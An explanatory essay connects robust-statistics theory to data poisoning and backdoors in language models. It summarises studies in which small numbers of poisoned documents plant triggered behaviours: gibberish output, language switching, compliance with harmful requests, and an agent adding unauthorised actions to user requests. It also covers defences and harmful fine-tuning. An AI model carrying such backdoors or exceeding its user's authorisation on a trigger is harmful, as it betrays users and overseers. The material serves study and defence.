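All these estimators assume that clean points are in the majority. Suppose instead that a data set contains 500 measurements clustered around 0 and 500 clustered around 50, and that the clusters have the same shape. One is real and the other is the adversary's copy. Swapping their roles leaves the data unchanged, so no calculation on the data can say which cluster is real. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use this symmetry to explain why estimation looks impossible from one half upwards. (Gregory Valiant, the third author, is not the Leslie Valiant who defined PAC learning.)

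The same barrier appears in the condition on total variation distance. At ε = 1/2, the ratio ε/(1−ε) equals 1, which is the largest possible distance between two distributions, so the adversary can make any two clean distributions indistinguishable.

The barrier depends on the adversary's power to invent points. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, study an adversary who can only hide observations and must let each one through with probability at least 1−ε. Even if ε is 0.9, so that up to nine tenths of the data may be hidden, a statistician who knows that the clean data is normal with a known spread can estimate the mean to any accuracy. This is possible because, far enough from the centre, two normal curves with different means differ by more than a factor of ten, which is more than this adversary can disguise.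 However, the sample size needed grows exponentially as the required error shrinks.

### A short list, or a little verified data

Charikar and colleagues describe two ways to make progress when only a fraction α of the data is clean and an adversary can invent the rest. In Huber's terms, α is 1−ε, and the interesting cases are α ≤ 1/2.

In *list-decodable learning*, an idea from a 2008 paper by Maria-Florina Balcan and others, the learner outputs several answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. With two equal clusters, it would report both centres. If 1 per cent of the data is clean, the adversary can build 99 fake clusters of the same size as the real one, so the list needs about 100 entries. In general, it needs about 1/α entries, where α is the fraction of the data that is clean.

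The list doesn't need many more answers, because each plausible answer must have enough data to support it. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) sketch the argument for normal data. Suppose α is 0.01 and someone proposes 400 possible means, all far apart. To be plausible, each needs a cluster containing 1 per cent of the data. Because the means are far apart, at least half of each cluster lies in a region where no other candidate's curve is higher. These regions don't overlap, so the 400 candidates would need at least 0.5 per cent of the data each, or 200 per cent in total, and they can't all be plausible.

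The other approach is the *semi-verified model*, in which the learner also has a small set of verified examples, known to come from the target. The learner first draws up the list, then breaks the symmetry by checking which entry agrees with the verified examples. In fine-tuning, the base model might similarly serve as a trusted starting point, although it is not a set of examples.

The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong answers, seven are enough for a list of 100, and doubling the list adds one more. Real candidates may be harder to separate, which multiplies the number by some constant. Charikar and colleagues also show how to turn a method that uses verified data into one that produces a list without it. If the method needs three verified examples, a learner with none can run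 it on random sets of three from the untrusted data. With α = 0.01, about one set in a million is entirely clean, so running the method on a few million sets gives a list that very likely contains a good answer.

For clean data with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the best answer on their list has an error of about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors. At α = 0.01 the error is 10σ, which is poor by ordinary standards but does not grow with the number of dimensions. Chen, Compton and colleagues explain that earlier methods were limited because they look for a well-behaved set of points that contains at least a fraction α of the clean ones. The average of 1 per cent of the clean points can be almost 10σ from the true mean, so finding that 1 per cent does not give a more accurate estimate.

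### More accuracy from a longer list

If the clean data is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, earlier efficient algorithms could reduce the error to a constant multiple of √log(1/α), where √log(1/α) is about 2.1 at α = 0.01. No method can do better with a list whose length is at most a fixed power of 1/α. Chen, Compton and colleagues found that a longer list can make the error arbitrarily small. A list of length about exp(log²(1/α)/γ²), up to a constant in the exponent, is necessary and sufficient for an error of γ, regardless of the number of dimensions.

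Such lists are extremely long. With α = 0.01, a target error of half a standard deviation and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives about e⁸⁵ entries. Choosing among them takes only about 340 verified examples, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the list's length divided by γ². In 10,000 dimensions, reaching the same accuracy with verified data alone would take about 40,000 examples.

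Data that is 99 per cent bad can therefore replace most of the verified data in principle, but not in practice at these settings, because the proven algorithm needs an untrusted sample whose size grows exponentially with the length of the list. The authors call their algorithm efficient in the sense that, for fixed α and γ, its running time grows as a power of the number of dimensions.

### As the clean share approaches zero

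The guarantees of Charikar and colleagues have no sharp threshold like the one at one half. They get steadily weaker as α falls. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Clean share α | Length of list | Error of best answer | Halvings needed to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4σ | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2σ | 3.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 10σ | 6.6 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100σ | 13.3 |
| approaching 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

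A few verified examples cannot make up for very heavy corruption, even though the last column grows slowly. They only help the learner choose from the list, and the best answer on the list gets worse as the clean share falls. The average of k verified examples in d dimensions has an error of about σ√(d/k). With seven examples and 10,000 dimensions that is 38σ, which is worse than the 10σ available from a data set that is 1 per cent clean. Once the clean share falls below k/d, or 0.07 per cent here, the learner would do better to discard the untrusted data and average the seven examples.

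When α is zero, the list carries no guarantee, because none of the untrusted data has to resemble the target. Any verified examples are as informative as before, but they are the learner's only reliable information about the target.

### Counting sources instead of examples

Everything so far treats the data as one pool of separate examples, but often the learner also knows which source sent each example. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, give the example of a company that wants to use data from millions of phones to learn which words people type, when a few of the phones belong to saboteurs. Each source sends a batch of k observations, and ε is now the share of sources that are bad. A bad source can send anything, and can decide what to send after seeing all the good batches.

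Suppose an adversary controls a fraction ε of the sources, and each source supplies k examples. If the good sources all draw from the same distribution, the best achievable error is of order ε/√k, compared with ε for separate examples. With a fair coin, an adversary who controls 10 per cent of individual tosses and reports them all as heads raises the overall share of heads from 50 to 55 per cent. If the tosses instead arrive in batches of 100 and the adversary controls 10 per cent of the batches, a batch of 100 heads would be easy to detect, because the share of heads in an honest batch typically varies by about 5 percentage points. An adversary who avoids detection by reporting about 55 heads per batch raises the overall share by only half a percentage point.

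Larger batches therefore make each bad source less harmful. Qiao and Valiant proved their upper bound only for ε below 1/900. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm that works for any corrupted share below one half, and reports tests with up to 49 per cent of batches corrupted. At one half the symmetry argument applies again, with two equal groups of sources in place of two equal clusters of points.

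*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to learning rules. Suppose ten organisations contribute equal-sized data sets and three of them are malicious. If the learner pools everything, 30 per cent of the examples are corrupt. At that rate of malicious noise, a learner that gives definite answers cannot guarantee an error below 0.3/0.7, or 43 per cent. If the learner keeps track of which organisation supplied each example, its error can approach that of the best available rule as each organisation supplies more data. This holds for any class of rules that is learnable in the ordinary way from large enough samples, as long as fewer than half of the sources are malicious.

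Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that pooling the data and then applying a robust training method cannot achieve this, because pooling removes the information about which source sent which data. Adding more sources of the same size does not necessarily help either, because each source has to supply enough data for the learner to judge it.

Learners with some verified data can tolerate a majority of bad sources. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider reviewers who each answer yes-or-no questions about a random selection of items. If each reviewer covers ten items and the good ones are always right, the learner can recover nearly all the answers when just over 1 in 1,024 reviewers is good. The learner also needs the true answers for some items, but the number needed does not grow with the total.

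The figure 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the number of ways to answer ten questions. If exactly 1 in 1,024 reviewers is good, the rest can spread evenly over the 1,023 other sets of answers. Every set is then equally common, so the reviews contain no information about which one is correct. With one item per reviewer, the same formula puts the threshold back at one half. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, since the number of reviewers has to grow roughly as the tenth power of the number of items. Honest mistakes also raise the threshold, to about 1 in 357 if good reviewers get 10 per cent of items wrong.

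Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, give a more practical scheme for labelling data with hired workers. Their learner gives the same item to several workers. Suppose 20 per cent of the workers are reliable and never make mistakes. If more than 80 per cent agree on an answer, at least one reliable worker must be among them, so the answer is right. If agreement is weaker, the learner can look up the true answer and dismiss everyone who got it wrong. The full method tolerates a small error rate among reliable workers, and the number of true answers it needs does not grow with the size of the training set.

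A learner may also know in advance that some sources are more reliable than others. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) give each example its own known probability of being corrupt. For bounded data, they show that the learner does about as well as possible by choosing a cut-off t, discarding every example whose probability is above t, and averaging the rest. The squared error is then of order 1/N + t², where N is the number of examples kept. Suppose the learner has 100 examples known to be clean and 10,000 doubtful ones. If each doubtful example has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, including them cuts the squared error from 0.01 to 0.0026. If the chance is 20 per cent, including them raises the error from 0.01 to 0.04. If every example has a probability of one half or more, robust estimation is impossible in general.

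These methods need more than one source, or some verified data, because they work by comparison. With ten sources, the corrupted share can be 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on, but with one source it can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Konstantinov and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires this share to be below one half. It therefore covers a single source only when that source is honest, and that case is ordinary PAC learning. A customer who writes a whole fine-tuning file is one source, however many conversations the file contains.

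## Proportion or number: which measure of corrupted data matters

Every limit so far has been a proportion of either the examples or the sources. Under such a limit, a spammer who sends 100 of an organisation's 10,000 messages is as dangerous as one who sends 10,000 of its 1,000,000, because both send 1%. Experiments on language models suggest that proportion is the wrong measure for one kind of attack, which needs roughly the same number of bad examples regardless of how many good ones the training set contains.

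The attack plants a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model otherwise works normally, whereas the dictionary attack spoiled a spam filter for everyone who used it.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They compared the *perplexity* of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant that the text was visibly garbled.

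With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up a very different share of each training set:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share from the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
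| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If success had depended on the proportion of corrupted documents in the training data, an attacker who succeeded with 250 documents against the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 against the largest.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Through OpenAI's service, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With each set, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch more than 80 per cent of the time. That range is at least 5 per cent of the smallest set and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

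They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. From a curve fitted to those runs, they estimate that 80 per cent success requires about 30 corrupted examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. The number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the set's size, though they warn that other curves would fit the same results.

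The training settings matter much more. In sets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 to 20 when the team raised the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, by a factor of 16. Packing more poisoned examples into each update raised the number needed. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack requires a certain number of successive updates that contain some poison. If so, the number of poisoned examples is only a proxy for the number of such updates.

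Clean data can also undo a backdoor if it comes afterwards. In the Llama runs where all the poisoned data came first, around 100,000 harmless examples then brought the attack's success rate close to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate fell below 30 per cent after only 100 examples that directly countered the unwanted behaviour by answering German questions in English. The models and backdoors differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a clean example has more effect when it addresses the behaviour the attacker planted.

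### Harder behaviours need more examples

The 250-document result came from teaching models to write gibberish, which is easy to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that an attacker could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model, which would be much larger than any model in the experiment. Several studies from 2026 have tried to plant more demanding behaviours.

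Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, used fine-tuning to try to plant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that runs commands for its user. The backdoor was meant to make the model add an unauthorised action to the one the user had requested. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when nearly half the training set was poisoned, but models commonly acquired it at about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend when runs were grouped by the proportion of poisoned examples.

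This supports the claim that the number of corrupted examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number here is at least ten times what Souly and colleagues needed in fine-tuning. Near the boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 per cent, so the number is not a sharp threshold.

The share of poisoned data affected how well models confined the backdoor to triggered requests. Of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor from data that was at most half poisoned, 31 showed it on no more than 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 that acquired it from mostly poisoned data did as well. The number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the behaviour, while the benign examples taught it to respond normally when the trigger was absent.

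*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a universal number. The researchers poisoned only the text used for initial training, so the backdoor had to survive several later stages of clean training. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the model misbehaved in at least one of 32 attempts. Even by that generous measure, 250 documents produced no successes in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With one type of trigger, 50,000 documents succeeded on 0.6 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest.

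Those figures fit neither a constant number nor a constant share. But each comes from a single run, and otherwise identical runs elsewhere in the study differed by a factor of 30. The documents were also short, at about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. Length doesn't explain the gap. The 420,000 tokens that were enough for their gibberish attack equal about 2,100 of the short documents, but the attack using 2,500 short documents succeeded on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts.

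Corrupting a larger model may take less poisoned data. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the same 100-billion-token collection for all three models, and their most effective attack succeeded on 13 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 52 per cent in the middle one and 93 per cent in the largest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a reliable backdoor took about 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model.

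No fixed number of corrupted examples, such as 250, is enough for every attack. The number needed depends on the behaviour, the model and the training that follows, just as the smallest set of examples a teacher needs to convey a rule depends on the rule. The narrower finding that adding unrelated clean data barely raises this number has held up best, at least in fine-tuning.

### Overall quality still depends on the share

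Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned training data harms a model's performance on ordinary text. They trained pairs of models with the same design, amount of text and training schedule, one on clean text and the other on text with a controlled share ε of poison. They compared the two models' perplexity on clean text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and as training went on.

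That is surprising, because a smooth model should give an exponent of 2. The loss on clean data is shaped like a bowl, with the best weights at the bottom. Mixing in a little poison tilts the bowl and moves its lowest point by a distance proportional to ε. Because the bowl is nearly flat at the bottom, this shift raises the clean loss in proportion to the square of that distance, and therefore to ε².

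For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, with loss w² on clean data and (w−1)² on poisoned data. If a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the learner minimises (1−ε)w² + ε(w−1)², which is lowest at w = ε. The clean loss there is ε², so raising the poisoned fraction from 1 to 10 per cent raises the clean loss a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01.

Halder and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the losses are analytic (smooth enough to equal their power series) and the bowl curves upwards in every direction. A fractional exponent therefore means one of these conditions fails. They suggest the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information.

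In their simplified model, the learner cuts off extreme values at τ. A low cutoff discards clean information, and a high one gives each poisoned example more influence. If the probability of a value above t falls as t^(−q), the lost information shrinks as τ^(−(q−1)) while the influence of the poison grows as ετ. Choosing τ to balance the two leaves an excess error of order ε^(2−2/q). The exponent is 1.5 when q = 4 and 1 when q = 2. These rates match the squared errors in robust mean estimation for data with bounded fourth moments and bounded variance, respectively.

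This calculation assumes plenty of clean data about every feature. If only a handful of examples bear on each feature, a single poisoned example can outweigh the clean data about one feature. The exponent is then q/(q+2). When q = 2, this is one half, so cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage only by a factor of 10.

The proofs concern a stylised linear model. To connect it to language models, Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cutoff. This argument requires assumptions about the shape of the loss that they have not established. The measured power law doesn't depend on the argument, but they warn that the law may not hold when the share of poison is very small.

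### How a backdoor fits within an error bound

Damage to a model can follow a power law in the share of poisoned data even if the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack is nearly constant. The two findings are compatible because Halder and colleagues tested their models on clean text, while Souly and colleagues tested what happened after the trigger. At a poison share of 0.00016 per cent, a power law with exponent 1 predicts damage of 0.0000016 times its constant, which is too little to notice. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

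PAC learning has the same blind spot because it averages error over the target distribution. If a trigger appears in one in a billion genuine inputs, failing on all of them adds only one billionth to a model's error. At a noise rate of 0.00016 per cent, the Kearns–Li bound allows an error of about 1.6 in a million, which is as much as 1,600 such triggers would add. A backdoor therefore doesn't contradict the bound, although the comparison is loose because the bound concerns classifiers, not language models. The harm comes after release, when the attacker can supply the trigger as often as they like and the inputs no longer follow the target distribution.

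Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a learner has enough spare capacity to learn a backdoor. Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each word, and the made-up word "zorvel" never appears in real mail. The weight on "zorvel" can take any value without affecting real mail. An attacker adds the word to some spam, labels those messages legitimate, and gets them into the training set. A filter that fits all its training data must then pass spam containing "zorvel", while still handling all other mail as well as before.

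Manoj and Blum call this spare room *memorization capacity*. It is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the learner can label in any way while still agreeing with the target on real data. If a linear rule has d features but real data vary in only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. Manoj and Blum proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a learner that minimises training error exactly when the capacity is at least one, counting only sets of inputs that the attacker could produce by adding a trigger. A linear rule has no such capacity if real data fill a region in every direction, because agreeing with the target on all of that region fixes the rule everywhere else.

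Their theorem also helps explain why clean data doesn't dilute the attack. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the failure rate the attacker will accept, and does not depend on the number of clean examples. For a filter with 1,000 word weights and a backdoor that works 90 per cent of the time, on the order of 10,000 poisoned examples suffice, whether the organisation has a hundred thousand clean messages or a hundred million. No clean message contains "zorvel", so none corrects the weight the filter gives that word.

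The formula greatly overestimates how much corrupted data an attacker needs. For a network with 13 billion parameters, it would give a number in the billions, but 250 documents were enough. It explains why the amount of clean data doesn't matter, but not why the number of corrupted documents needed is so small or why it doesn't grow with the model.

The proportion of poisoned data matters again when the defender tries to clean the dataset. Manoj and Blum show that finding the poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to learning a rule that resists every possible trigger. They assume that poison makes up at most a third of the data when proving one direction of this near-equivalence, and at most a sixth when proving the other.

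### Guarantees for a given number of bad examples

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the harm that k poisoned examples can do when a defender discards outliers and then fits a classifier to the remaining data. If the attacker cannot influence the rule for discarding outliers, every poisoned example that survives must lie in a region the defender knows, so there is a maximum loss it can cause. With n clean examples and k poisoned ones, the average loss is at most the clean average plus k/n times that maximum. The defender chooses the model that minimizes this total. The bound is approximate because it assumes that the data set is large and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data.

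The certificate's usefulness depends on the data. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, adding 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones could not push the error above 7 per cent, and the best attack found reached no more than 4 per cent. On IMDB film reviews, adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. Reviews contain thousands of words that have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker has many ways to do harm with poisoned reviews that don't look like outliers.

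The defender in those tests knew the true centre of each class, which is an unrealistic advantage. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data instead, 30 per cent poison raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40 per cent. As with the spam defence that needed untouched test mail, the guarantee relied on information the attacker could not alter.

Voting can guarantee that a limited number of added examples did not change a particular answer. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes the majority answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so an added example affects only one part and can change only one vote. Suppose 800 of 1,000 classifiers call a message spam and 200 call it legitimate. Each changed vote narrows the lead of 600 by two, so 299 added examples could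 not have altered the outcome. Unlike a bound on average error, this guarantee covers inputs that contain a trigger, as long as the vote on them is lopsided enough.

The protection reduces accuracy, because each classifier sees only a thousandth of the data. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because the thousand versions would rarely write the same reply and few companies could afford to train a thousand large models from scratch.

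Computer scientists developed *differential privacy* to protect people whose records appear in a data set. It limits the influence of each example by adding randomness to training. In its simplest form, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most eᵖ, where a smaller p means stronger privacy. Adding k examples can multiply it by at most e^(kp). Suppose p is 0.01 and a model trained without the attacker's data would have a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful behaviour. A hundred poisoned examples could raise that chance to 0.27 per cent, and five hundred could raise it to 15 per cent. Practical versions usually allow a small extra probability that the limit fails, which further weakens the guarantee for large groups.

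All three methods suit an attacker who contributes a small part of the data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most research on backdoors likewise poisons 5 per cent of the data or less, because it assumes an outsider who has to avoid the model builder's notice. A malicious builder can poison everything. The table shows what happens to each guarantee as the attacker's part of a 1,000-example set grows. The voting column assumes 100 classifiers that all agree, and the privacy column uses the figures above:

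| Attacker's examples (k) | Outlier removal: multiple of the worst loss added to the bound | Voting: is the answer guaranteed? | Privacy: highest chance of the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | yes | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.01 | yes | 0.11% |
| 49 | 0.05 | yes | 0.16% |
| 100 | 0.11 | no | 0.27% |
| 500 | 1 | no | 15% |
| 1,000 | no limit | no | no limit |

Using more classifiers would extend the voting guarantee, but never to half the data. With one classifier per example, the maximum, each classifier learns from a single example, and a unanimous vote of 1,000 is safe against 499 bad examples. The bound for outlier removal is meaningless at k = 1,000 because it depends on clean data, and none remain.

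Only differential privacy can still give a useful limit when the attacker supplies every example, and only if p is tiny. In fine-tuning, the limit then compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, which is what remains if the provider removes the whole file. With p = 0.0007, a file of 1,000 examples could at most roughly double the base model's chance of any behaviour, harmful or not. The same limit would apply to the insurance firm's 1,000 support conversations, so if the base model had a 1 per cent chance of answering a question the way the firm wanted, fine-tuning could raise it to about 2 per cent at most.

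## What the bounds say when the fraction is one hundred per cent

A sole supplier's share of the data exceeds every threshold in the theory, yet honest customers such as the insurance firm still get useful models. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee a small error only when certain conditions hold. A file from a single supplier breaks some of those conditions.

The accuracy guarantees for malicious noise and Huber contamination rest on four premises:

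1. A target exists, and whoever supplies the data cannot change it.
2. A positive share of the data reflects the target.
3. Success means coming close to the target.
4. The learner knows nothing beyond the sample and its assumptions about how the sample arose.

The first three are familiar from the definitions of Kearns and Li. Their model also includes the fourth, because the learner receives nothing except noisy examples and three numbers: the accuracy it must reach, the confidence it must have, and an upper limit on the noise rate. (Voting and differential privacy are a separate case. They need no target, because they limit only how far extra examples can move the outcome.)

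For fine-tuning, suppose the target is the provider's policy, meaning the response the provider would want the model to give to each prompt, including refusals. A customer cannot change the policy by uploading a file, and the provider can judge the tuned model against it. But nothing ensures that any of the file reflects the policy, and the learner starts with a great deal of information that isn't in the file.

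### The same file under any policy

When ε is 1 in Huber's mixture, (1−ε)P + εQ, the clean distribution P drops out, leaving only Q, which the supplier chose. In Kearns and Li's proof, the adversary had to balance planted examples against honest ones so that two rival rules produced identical data. A sole supplier has no honest examples to balance and can submit the same file whatever the policy is.

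Suppose a provider's policy is either to give personal investment advice or to decline, and a learner initially assigns a 70 per cent probability to declining. By Bayes' rule, a fine-tuning file should change that probability only if the supplier was more likely to send it under one policy than under the other. If the supplier would have sent the same file either way, the probability should stay at 70 per cent, however many examples the file contains.

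Some suppliers do send informative files. A firm might study the provider's rules and write a thousand examples that follow them. But a supplier who ignored the rules could write a file that looks just as orderly, and the learner cannot tell the two apart without already knowing the rules. Charikar and colleagues similarly point out that a large untrusted data set clearly cannot reduce the amount of trusted data a learner needs if one assumes nothing about the untrusted data. All their positive results assume that some share of it is genuine.

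The theory's guarantees of accuracy cover a narrower range of ε than its lower bounds on error. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) studies how to estimate a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. For banded and sparse matrices, two common special cases, its guarantees assume that ε is below one fifth. Its lower bounds hold for every ε from 0 to 1. At 100 per cent, only the lower bounds apply, and they imply that no method can guarantee a squared error below some fixed constant, however large the sample.

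So a provider cannot count on a customer's file to teach the model the provider's preferred behaviour. This limit is mild, because the provider has already taught the model when to refuse and no provider expects customers to do so.

### One file, two targets

A customer might object to the figure of 100 per cent. They wrote every example to show the task they want done, so as a sample of that task the file contains no errors at all. The figure depends on whose target one uses, and there is also a third quantity, the share of the file that comes from one party. The table shows all three for some invented files of 1,000 examples, assuming that the insurer's conversations comply with the provider's policy:

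| File | Supplied by one party | Corrupted, judged by the customer's task | Corrupted, judged by the provider's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer's support conversations | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half support conversations, half answers to requests the model should refuse | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Only answers to requests the model should refuse | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is the *harmful ratio*, the share of harmful examples in the uploaded file. Research on fine-tuning services often reports this number and calls it poisoning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), for example, defines a "poison ratio" as the harmful proportion of the user's data, where the provider controls the training procedure and the user controls the file. At a ratio of 10 per cent, the same user supplied both the harmful examples and the other 90 per cent, so no outsider has corrupted someone else's data.

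If the customer's task is the target, the file meets all the conditions of ordinary PAC learning, because every example reflects that target and the noise rate is zero. In theory, then, the model will probably learn the task, given enough examples and a suitable learner. The same result applies whether the task is handling insurance claims or answering requests that the provider wants refused.

If the customer's task and the provider's policy conflict, a model that succeeds at one fails at the other. Suppose the two require different responses on 90 per cent of the prompts the customer cares about. If the tuned model departs from the task on only 5 per cent of those prompts, it must violate the policy on at least 85 per cent, because its mistakes can bring it back into line with the policy on at most 5 per cent. In general, the error against the policy is at least the rate at which the task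 and the policy disagree minus the error against the task, so this lower limit rises as the model learns the task better.

A customer who supplies the whole fine-tuning set to remove a model's refusals wants the learner to succeed. In the malicious-noise model, by contrast, the adversary wants it to fail, so a more capable learner is a better defence.

Diakonikolas and Kane distinguish agnostic learning from robust statistics. In *agnostic learning*, a branch of learning theory that doesn't assume any rule fits the data perfectly, the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best available rule on all of the data. In robust statistics, it tries to fit only the uncorrupted part. Standard fine-tuning is agnostic in this sense, because it lowers the loss on the whole file without trying to identify parts to ignore.

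Someone who designs a defence therefore has to measure both how well the model resists harmful fine-tuning and how well it can still learn harmless tasks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets a separate condition for each. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and the highest score they will accept. A model has strong *resistance* if no amount of harmful fine-tuning pushes it above that limit, and weak resistance if doing so takes a minimum number of training steps, ideally more than the attacker can run. A model has *trainability* if it can still learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as before. Trainability is optional, because a model that nobody could fine-tune for any purpose would also be safe from this attack.

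These definitions assume that the attacker has plenty of harmful data and limit how much training the attacker can do, without using a contamination fraction. They also let the defender decide what counts as harm, which the paper acknowledges is contentious. Theorems about corrupted data can't settle that question because they take the target as given.

### What the learner already knows

The provider's main worry is that the model will lose refusals it already has. The classic bounds don't cover this loss because they assume a learner that starts untrained, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode the provider's policy, at least roughly.

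Fine-tuning with a step size of zero returns the base model whatever the file contains, just as the estimator that always returns 7 ignores its data. Unlike 7, the base model is a fairly good answer from the provider's point of view, so a learner can ignore data that is 100 per cent corrupt and still do well against the target. However, this learner also ignores the insurance firm's data.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) studied what happens between these extremes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, separately on chemistry questions, software tool use and American bar exam questions. They then measured nine abilities the model already had, including general knowledge, coding, refusal of harmful prompts and resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts worded to get around refusals).

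On chemistry, the settings that best balanced new and old abilities raised accuracy by 34.6 percentage points and lowered the average of the nine older scores by 1.4. The settings with the highest chemistry score raised accuracy by another 2.2 points but lowered the older average by another 7.1. Lower learning rates, often with smaller batches, gave similar gains with much less forgetting. The trade-off was worse on the bar exam, where the best balance from ordinary fine-tuning raised the exam score by 23.3 points and lowered the older average by 9.9.

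So a model can train on a file that contains none of the provider's data and keep most of what the provider taught it. This is some evidence that a fraction of 100 per cent need not be ruinous, but the three files contained only harmless tasks that the model's policy allowed. The averages could also hide larger losses in refusals, because most of the damage was on tests where the model writes its own answer, and both safety tests are of that kind.

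The fine-tuning settings matter a great deal, and the provider does not always choose them. Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs of forgetting that they could measure without testing the old abilities. They tracked how far the weights moved and how well the model fitted the new data, but neither measure distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the rest. A provider therefore has to use its own prompts to test whether the model still follows its policy.

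### One part in a billion

If the base model's knowledge counts, perhaps the data it was trained on should count too. The right fraction would then be the customer's share of all the text used to train the model, including the fine-tuning set, which is very small instead of 100 per cent.

Suppose a customer uploads 100 examples of 200 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*). The customer's share of the total is about 1.3 parts in a billion. Under Kearns and Li's bound, that much malicious noise could cause an error of about 1.3 in a billion, which is too small for anyone to notice.

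The arithmetic is right, but the theorem doesn't apply here. In the robust-statistics version, the learner gets one pooled set of points. In the malicious-noise version, each new example has the same chance of being uncorrupted, so uncorrupted examples appear throughout the sample. A learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples gets the same answer whatever order it reads them in. The data are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information.

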